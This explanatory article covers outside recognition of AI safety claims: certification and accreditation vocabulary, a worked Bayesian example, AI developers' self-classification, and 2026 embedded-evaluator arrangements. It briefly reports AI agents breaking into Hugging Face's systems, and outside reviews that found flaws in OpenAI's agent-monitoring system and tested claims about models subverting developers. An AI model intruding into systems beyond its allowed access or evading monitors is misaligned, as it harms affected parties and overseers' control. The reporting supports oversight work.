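# Outside Recognition of AI Safety Claims, Certificates and Classifications

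## What does outside recognition add to a safety claim?

Outside recognition of an AI safety claim is a decision by someone other than the developer to treat the claim, or the body that vouches for it, as valid for some purpose. The decision may come from a regulator who lets a product onto the market, a judge, an insurer, a purchasing department or the public. The purpose needs to be stated each time, because a regulator may not accept a certificate that satisfies a corporate buyer. Engineers and trade officials used the word long before AI. Electropedia's *recognition* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as acknowledging that an assessment result from another person or body is valid.

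AI developers have mostly tested their own models, written up the results themselves and often assigned each model a risk level on their own scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives two reasons to doubt these assessments. A developer may fail to foresee what outsiders will do with its system, and it has a financial interest in the result, so managers may press safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about self-certification. It also reports that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have a stake in its argument.

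Outside testing can make a model safer even if nobody else learns the result. Outside recognition matters to people who must make decisions about the model but cannot test it themselves.

### The vocabulary

The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) share a vocabulary standard for this work, ISO/IEC 17000. Its central term is conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements (ISO/IEC, 2020). Products, processes, people, organisations and claims can all be assessed, including a claim in a company's safety report. The requirements can be detailed or general, and they need not concern safety.

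ISO/IEC sort assessments by who does the work:

- In a **first-party** assessment, the provider of the thing assesses it. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party.
- In a **second-party** assessment, someone with a user's interest does the work. Purchasers belong here and so, less obviously, do regulators who apply product law to protect consumers.
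- In a **third-party** assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest either.

Writers on AI use "third-party" more loosely than ISO/IEC does. Brundage and colleagues count government testing of models as third-party, though one could argue that, under ISO/IEC's definitions, a state agency acting for the public is on the user's side.

In an attestation, an assessor reviews the evidence, decides that it shows the requirements are met, and issues a statement saying so. ISO/IEC call this a declaration when the provider issues the statement and certification when a third party does. The document that results from certification is a certificate. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of assessment. Every attestation has a scope, which is the range of things or characteristics it covers.

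"Self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in terms, though the phrase is common. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an attempt at it. The researchers assessed a facial emotion recognition system against a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and then compared their exercise with the requirements of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. They concluded that it did not amount to the conformity assessment in the Act. The Act prescribes particular procedures, and a structured assessment by another method does not count.

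ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation, which people tend to confuse when they make safety claims. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, for example that a model refused a given share of dangerous requests in a test, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. "This model is safe to deploy" is a claim about the future, so an assessor can at most find it plausible.

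### Claims, classifications, certificates, labels and approvals

People use these five words almost interchangeably in talk about AI safety, and they carry very different weight.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made claims about its own product in a report on the risk of sabotage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the report, which added a second opinion to claims that remained Anthropic's own. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, rank that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides.

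The EU AI Act classes remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and some biometric categorisation as high risk, but not software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The class determines the provider's duties but doesn't measure the system's quality, so a high-risk system may be excellent. ISO/IEC (2021) make the same distinction in their standard on marks of conformity, which excludes markings that indicate only a classification.

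Under one of the schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced in October 2026, BSI assesses how well a company controls the risks of a particular AI product. A company that passes receives a technical report and a certificate that refers to two published frameworks for managing AI risk. According to Biometric Update, the assessment does not replace any assessments required by law.

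A label lets a buyer see the result of an assessment at a glance. ISO/IEC (2003) defined a third-party mark of conformity as a protected mark that an assessor issues to show that something meets specified requirements. BSI awarded its AI Performance Mark of Trust to the facial recognition company Corsight in February 2026. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* describes the benchmarks behind the mark as covering performance, accountability and governance. A passer-by who sees only the words "Mark of Trust" could assume it covers much more.

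Electropedia's *approval* (2013) defines an approval as permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions. The nearest AI example comes from medicine. Manufacturers of many medical devices cannot sell in the EU without a certificate from a notified body, an organization that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments under product law, so the certificate is close to a permission to sell. BSI is a notified body, and its *Building trust in AI* (2025) reports more than 50 reviews of AI systems under the EU's medical device rules.

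### The chain from requirement to decision

Recognition has four parts: a requirement, an assessor who checks a system against it, someone who vouches for the assessor, and someone who acts on the result. Europe has most of these in place for biometric AI.

The requirement comes partly from EN 18286, a standard on the quality management that the AI Act expects of providers. BSI published the British edition in July 2026. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) describes the standard as giving a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume a firm that follows it meets the law unless someone shows otherwise. BSI and DEKRA, a testing and certification company, both want to be assessors. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA for biometric AI systems, and BSI (2026) announced in March that it had received a temporary accreditation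 from the council. Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Accreditation of inspection bodies and laboratories* describes accreditation as proof that an organisation works competently, impartially and independently.

As of October 2026, neither BSI nor DEKRA had announced that it had completed the last step, designation by a government as a notified body under the AI Act. Biometric Update reports that until BSI is designated, its biometric service can help a provider prepare but cannot supply the formal certification. BSI's sales page for the service, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, offers "accredited CE certification" (the CE mark is a manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU law), which a hurried customer could easily mistake for the formal certification.

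A chain can also be wholly private. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, announced full accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor in November 2026, after AIUC had watched it audit Cresta, which sells an AI platform for customer service. According to Sensiba (2026), the auditor reviews code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs technical tests that include thousands of adversarial prompts. So AIUC wrote the requirement, accredits the assessor and does part of the assessing. The ISO/IEC vocabulary permits this, since an accreditor's authority may come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the scheme's owner, but a buyer may still want to know about it.

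In September 2026, large AI companies signed an accord at the White House committing themselves to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord provides nobody to vouch for those assessors. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), published in Fortune, objects that it leaves open who qualifies to do the work and what independence requires. Two developers could therefore honour the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a stricter rule, but the omission she describes is real.

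Biometric Update suggests that anyone seeking an assessment ask what the assessor will examine, against which requirements, who the assessor is, and what the certificate will "actually be recognized for". The list is good but leaves out who vouches for the assessor.

### Four effects

**Permission to sell** is the most powerful thing recognition can give a firm, because a firm without it can't enter the market. The EU AI Act will require third-party assessment before some high-risk systems can be sold. EU legislators have postponed the relevant duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so this requirement does not yet apply to biometric AI.

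Outside recognition can give a company **a better position in court**, but only if a legislature or a judge gives it weight. ISO/IEC note in their definition of attestation that the statement does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees. California's legislature has begun to give audits weight, enacting two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Neither makes an audit a condition of doing business, but under one of them an audit can help to reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies would want this because nobody has settled what care a business owes when it deploys an advanced AI system. A decision that looked sensible at the time may look negligent after an accident, and an audit from before the accident is evidence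 of reasonable care. Critics worry about the same effect, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

**Commercial advantage** is the effect most sellers of certificates talk about. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists easier access to foreign markets, fewer duplicate compliance costs and lower liability risk. Brundage and colleagues add an argument about competition. If any company can call its product safe, customers cannot tell a company that pays for precautions from a careless one that spends less and makes the same claim. An audit that customers believe lets the careful company charge for its precautions. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm because they cannot price it, and audits might give them figures to use.

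**Public trust** is the vaguest of the four, because no institution is in a position to grant it. BSI cites a FocalData survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. However, BSI sells validation, the respondents were managers rather than the general public, and people who say they would trust a tool more may not buy it. Distrust can also spread from company to company across an industry, as Brundage and colleagues note of the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, and it can last for years.

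### When a certificate carries information

A certificate can have all four effects even if it provides no information about whether a system is safe. Whether it provides any depends on how often safe systems receive it compared with unsafe ones.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for a safety certificate and 700 of them are safe. The assessor passes 95% of the safe ones, or 665. Without seeing a certificate, we would give any one system a 70% chance of being safe. How much a certificate changes that chance depends on how many of the 300 unsafe systems also pass.

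| Share of unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems certified | Unsafe systems certified | Chance that a certified system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 665 | 30 | 665 / 695, about 96% |
| 60% | 665 | 180 | 665 / 845, about 79% |
| 95% | 665 | 285 | 665 / 950, exactly 70% |

If the assessor passes every system, safe or not, the chance is again 700 in 1,000, or 70%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write *s* for the share of applicants that are safe, *p* for the pass rate of the safe ones and *q* for the pass rate of the unsafe ones:

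P(safe, given a certificate) = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

The certificate multiplies the prior odds of safety by *p*/*q*. That factor is 9.5 when a tenth of unsafe systems pass and about 1.6 when 60% do. When *p* equals *q*, the factor is 1 and the certificate adds no evidence of safety. This can happen even if the assessor is not lenient. Deciding by coin toss would fail half of all applicants, but the chance that a certified system is safe would still be 70%.

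Rejecting many safe systems makes a certificate only slightly less reliable. If 60% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones passed, a certified system would still have about a 93% chance of being safe, though 280 of the 700 safe applicants would be rejected. The share of applicants that are safe to begin with matters more. If only 300 of the 1,000 were safe, an assessor that passed 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones would issue certificates that are right about 80% of the time.

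The same formula applies to a developer's own declaration. If a false declaration has no consequences, developers of unsafe systems declare safety as readily as everyone else, *q* rises to meet *p*, and the reader learns nothing. Penalties for false statements can keep *q* below *p*, which makes a declaration informative. Declarations and certificates are both informative only if something makes them harder to obtain for an unsafe system than for a safe one.

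An honest and skilled assessor can still have a high *q* if the requirement doesn't address the danger in question. BSI's scheme for language model applications can test whether answers are correct, consistent and free of toxic content. A chatbot could do well on all of these and still help a burglar, so chatbots that help burglars and chatbots that don't would pass at much the same rate. ISO/IEC 42001, a popular standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI, has a similar limitation. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that it sets no technical specification for any individual AI system. A narrow scope can also raise *q*. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report while major risks lie outside it, and customers who then take the report for a broader endorsement.

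### Recognising an assessor and endorsing a product

The Dutch Accreditation Council's accreditation of DEKRA is a judgement that DEKRA is competent to find out whether a biometric system meets the required standard, not a judgement about any system it may go on to assess. The two are easily confused. In DEKRA's announcement, an executive told manufacturers that they could rely on the company "with confidence that their products meet the bar" for security and reliability, but a competent assessor may also find that a product does not.

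Financial auditors have long faced this confusion, which Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap". The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as more limited. California's laws could open a similar gap. From 2029, anyone who conducts AI audits that the laws cover will have to register with a state agency and show the registration number in advertisements for those audits. Registering involves filing such things as contact details, a description of services and any accreditations held. A client could take the number to mean that the state approves of the auditor, or even of the AI system under audit, when it shows only that the auditor has registered.

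Recognition of the assessor still indirectly supports the safety claim about a product, because it gives outsiders a reason to believe that the assessor applies its procedure properly and that its pass rates are therefore what they should be. It cannot fix a requirement that misses the danger. If an accreditor withdraws its recognition, the certified products are as safe as before, but customers have one less reason to believe they are safe. One dangerous product with a certificate doesn't prove that the accreditor chose badly. In the stricter scheme in the table, 30 of the 695 certificates go to unsafe systems even though the assessor does everything right.

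## Who stands behind AI companies' own safety classifications?

The Dutch accreditor vouches for DEKRA, and DEKRA is to vouch for the biometric systems that pass its assessment. An AI company that places its own model in a risk class has no such backing. It writes the scale, runs the tests, decides the result and can change the scale later. Companies still make these decisions themselves, but during 2026 outsiders got a closer look at the evidence behind them, and a few gained the right to publish criticism that the company cannot block.

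### How a company classifies its own model

In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) introduced the practice of AI companies classifying their own models by risk. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and uses the results to assign each model a risk level. Anthropic promises to hold back any model that is too risky for its current safeguards until it has better ones. Other developers published similar policies, and OpenAI called its version the Preparedness Framework. These policies were voluntary when Obsolete wrote about them in May 2025, so a company could ignore its own without breaking the law.

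Anthropic reports the results in system cards, long documents that accompany its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes tests for three dangers: help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, and serious misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of the company's strongest model. Two months later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also relied on comparison. Anthropic found that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties and was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Comparing models saves a lot of work for a company that releases them two months apart, but a mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 could carry over to the assessment of Opus 5.

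Companies sometimes give their own models alarming ratings. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk on its own scale. Anthropic applied the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after testers found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Outsiders have more reason to believe these ratings than reassuring ones because they burden the company, although they also advertise a powerful product. Reassuring ratings need more checking, because a company that finds its model below a threshold can release it sooner and spend less on safeguards, whether or not the finding is right.

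OpenAI has invited outsiders to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they tested capabilities such as offensive hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. OpenAI describes the results as a supplement to its own evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. Each outside team uses its own methods and makes a claim about one capability, so OpenAI decides what the claims together mean for the model's rating.

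OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three methods the company uses on its own models: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It also explains where each method falls short. That is more useful than a rating alone, but a company can only list the weaknesses it has noticed and is willing to mention.

### Changing the scale

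In its 2023 RSP, Anthropic defined two safety levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It reached ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4, but Obsolete reported that the policy in force at the time did not publicly define ASL-4.

Anthropic disputed this. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, after which the levels stood for sets of safeguards and no longer had to be defined in advance. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted the second point but replied that the original promise had been more specific and had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is getting close to the next level. The new policy didn't include them.

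Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website, but left it out of the main list of revisions. Anyone relying on the 2023 promise would have had to compare the documents to discover that it was gone.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, including in February 2026, and a later edit changed CB-2, a chemical and biological weapons threshold it uses to classify models. The earlier wording focused on a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Under version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

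On a plain reading, the new threshold is higher. A model that saves a competent team of biologists a year of work but could not replace the best specialist in the field seems to meet the old description but not the new one. Anthropic may always have applied the threshold in the stricter sense, in which case the meaning of its past findings has not changed, but only Anthropic can know that. Comparing "CB-2 not reached" in two system cards therefore requires checking which version of the policy each one used.

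Companies can have good reason to revise their classification criteria. Nobody in 2023 could have foreseen exactly which capabilities would matter three years later, and standards bodies also update their documents. The problem is that a company revising its own criteria also has a model to classify under them. A provider that falls short of EN 18286, the European quality management standard, cannot change the standard to fit.

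### What outsiders could check

Until autumn 2026, most outside scrutiny of AI companies' own safety classifications came from short projects, and each developer negotiated the terms separately. METR did several of these projects.

METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the catastrophic risk that could follow if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. METR published two versions of the review, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines that the second version anticipated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists private material that the reviewers used, including a copy of the report that included five passages the public cannot read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers try to mark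 where a conclusion depends on this material. Readers still have to take METR's word about the five passages, but they know when they are doing so. Reviewers who work from documents that the company supplies can spot a weak inference, but they will struggle to notice what the company left out.

METR went further in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) working inside these companies are misaligned. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write out as they work. METR stated that, apart from the cases flagged in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers should expect a statement like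 this from every evaluator, since it does a developer no harm if it is true.

The third case is a check made after the event. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another safety nonprofit investigated and published their findings in August. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident and left out important details.

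Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, calls the result "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, but the judgement relies on what the investigators disclosed about their methods, and few company safety reports give critics as much detail. A more basic limit is that the investigation took place because something had already gone wrong. It could help explain the break-in, but an inquiry of this kind does not check the next classification before the company acts on it.

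While that inquiry was going on, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff between 21 July and 11 August, and found several vulnerabilities. They had an escort on site and used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the researchers could not reveal on their own what it had removed.

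METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every one affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the fixes were made. METR and Redwood also limited their findings to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, because OpenAI was expanding it during the review.

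The British and American government tests that Brundage and colleagues describe have led developers to fix models before release, but the public learns little from the tests about whether a developer classified a model correctly.

### What these checks lack

Brundage and colleagues identified the weaknesses in January 2026, before most of these projects. They argue that corporate accounts, consumer products and food supply chains receive more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does. Most outside assessments of AI rely on publicly available information and products. Public tests can't show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result, or whether a good result would hold up under other conditions. When developers do give outsiders more access, they use individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they have substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what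 is published.

Developers can answer that some of the information is dangerous or commercially valuable. Brundage and colleagues accept this but do not think it rules out outside review, because companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled conditions. A small team could read sensitive documents on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement and publish only its conclusions. The monitoring review at OpenAI worked roughly this way, but the evaluators had too little control over what they could publish.

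The paper's second complaint is that testing a model in isolation can lead to an "abstraction error," in which someone draws a conclusion about the whole company from one component. A model may pass every test even if the company running it leaves it unmonitored or unprotected from theft. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how the company makes decisions and uses models internally, and to say when their conclusions expire.

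The Hugging Face incident is evidence for this view. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, while the behaviour behind the break-in arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs that they deceive their developers, also argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if companies agree to admit them. Its argument about timing is still hard to dispute, because no test of a finished model can prevent harm done during its training.

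### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. Anthropic also conceded that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

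The White House accord of the same month is voluntary, and its signatories describe it rather loosely. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An evaluator tests how a model behaves, while an auditor judges a company's claims against stated criteria. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, a company can keep its pledge by working only with evaluators, and so might never have its own classification audited. Neither description mentions employee-level access, so the accord appears to ask for less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

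Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators publicly try to verify or refute each one. Apollo warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Influence on decisions is the hardest of these for an outsider to observe, since a company can publish a critical report and carry on as before.

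### What Anthropic had delivered by December

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

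Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had since become more open.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share those details too when the stakes justify it. Clubic also reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank examiner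 works for the state, whereas METR's team is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the third. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier, and its task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The outside specialists closest to the subject of CB-2 therefore need permission to publish from the company that wrote the threshold. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report.

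The Accenture partnership involves the most money. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and both Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity for this work. The partnership was also at an early stage in October. Anthropic has also said that it remains responsible for the safety of its models even with embedded evaluators. So METR can say publicly that a classification is wrong, but Anthropic still decides whether to change it.

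### What OpenAI had delivered by December

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Employees of the first three helped write the Brundage paper, so OpenAI did not pick compliant assessors. But the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who controls publication |
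|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter | Anthropic must approve |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Code, documents and some staff connected with the monitoring system | Both sides agreed on a broad public summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
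| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and evaluation results; staff whom OpenAI selects | Apollo; OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Transluce; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

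Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind that Apollo singles out as dangerous, but it cannot publish results about that model. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will read them.

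Apollo's assignment comes closest to the audit of claims that Apollo had asked for. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of four claims for a team of six to test: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The testing is meant to find out whether any of the four is false.

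The rules on conversations with staff are more restrictive. Employees can point Apollo towards an embarrassing problem, but Apollo cannot publish anything they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

METR plans two assessments. In one, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets the priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The other assessment again concerns monitoring, and the two sides had only a preliminary agreement on it.

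Goodfire's role looks different. It studies the internal workings of models, and the main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this resembles contract work. If he is right, it would count as a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC vocabulary, however useful it turns out to be.

Critics focused on the gap between OpenAI's pledge and its programme. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts Altman's phrase "employee level" with a pilot that "appears much more restrictive". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors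 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

That reply is reasonable for a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could offer so much more a month earlier. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, noting that it presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He also thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for acting without being forced to. ITPro takes OpenAI's reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act.

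The assessors will also not cover every kind of risk. Brundage and colleagues list four for auditors: misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as dependence on AI. OpenAI says that its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Theft and social harms are outside that focus. Astra's "Critical" cyber rating is mostly outside it too, because the rating concerns what the model could do in an attacker's hands.

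By early December, METR's team had been inside Anthropic for about seven weeks, while Transluce was only due to start at OpenAI. Transluce's six weeks there run into January 2027, and it hopes to return later in the first months of 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access. It has promised to report which access requests OpenAI turned down and how each refusal affected its conclusions.

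## How does accreditation work, and what does an accredited AI certificate prove?

METR, Apollo and Transluce assess AI developers at the developers' invitation, and no outside body had to approve the choice. In longer-established fields, a buyer can ask whether an accreditor has checked the assessor. Most countries have a government-backed national accreditor, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The United States has several accreditors, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Firms can usually sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer who wants an accredited certificate has to look for the accreditor's name on it.

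### From application to suspension

A firm that wants to certify how companies manage AI first applies to an accreditor. In its application, the firm lists the standards it wants to certify against, because accreditors approve firms only for particular kinds of work.

The accreditor first reviews the firm's documents. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) publishes its form for this review, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which lists the requirements clause by clause. The firm notes beside each clause where its manuals address it, and NABCB's assessors mark whether it complies and add comments. Many of the requirements are mundane, such as having a legally enforceable contract with every client, insurance or reserves to cover claims against the firm, and managers responsible for its certification decisions.

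Good documents show only that the firm has rules, so the assessors then visit its office to see whether staff follow them. They read client files, check auditors' training records and question the people who decide on certificates. Next, in a witnessed audit, they accompany the firm's auditors to a real client to judge the auditors, not the client. AIUC used the same method when it watched Sensiba audit Cresta.

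People at the accreditor who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the firm, and for what scope. A firm accredited for information security cannot issue accredited certificates for AI management until its accreditor extends the scope.

The accreditor keeps checking a certifier after accrediting it. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, allows at most two years between on-site assessments and at most five years before a full reassessment. Some accreditors come more often. *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the process as annual. If the accreditor finds serious problems, it can suspend the certifier's accreditation for some or all of its work, and the certifier may not issue accredited certificates in that area until it has fixed the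 problems. The accreditor can also withdraw accreditation permanently. The certifier's clients then need another accredited certifier to keep an accredited certificate, even if they have done nothing wrong.

### Which standard applies to whom

Accreditors assess each kind of body against a different standard. Each kind also produces a different type of result, and this difference matters more to someone relying on the result.

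| Standard | Who must meet it | What that body produces | What this would look like for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Accreditation of assessors | ANAB accredits a firm to certify AI management |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A certificate for the way an organisation runs part of its work | A certificate for a developer's handling of AI risk |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certificate for the product, process or service | A certificate for one version of a biometric system |
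| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A report on a particular item, often resting on professional judgement | An expert's examination of a chatbot in use at a hospital |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Test results | The share of dangerous requests that a model refused |

Most of what the public wants to know about an advanced model belongs in the last row, but the accredited certificates that AI developers advertise mostly come from the second. A laboratory can earn accreditation for a test only if it can show that its method works, and AI testers have few agreed methods. To help with this, Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the aim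 is to make results reproducible and comparable.

### Who checks the accreditors

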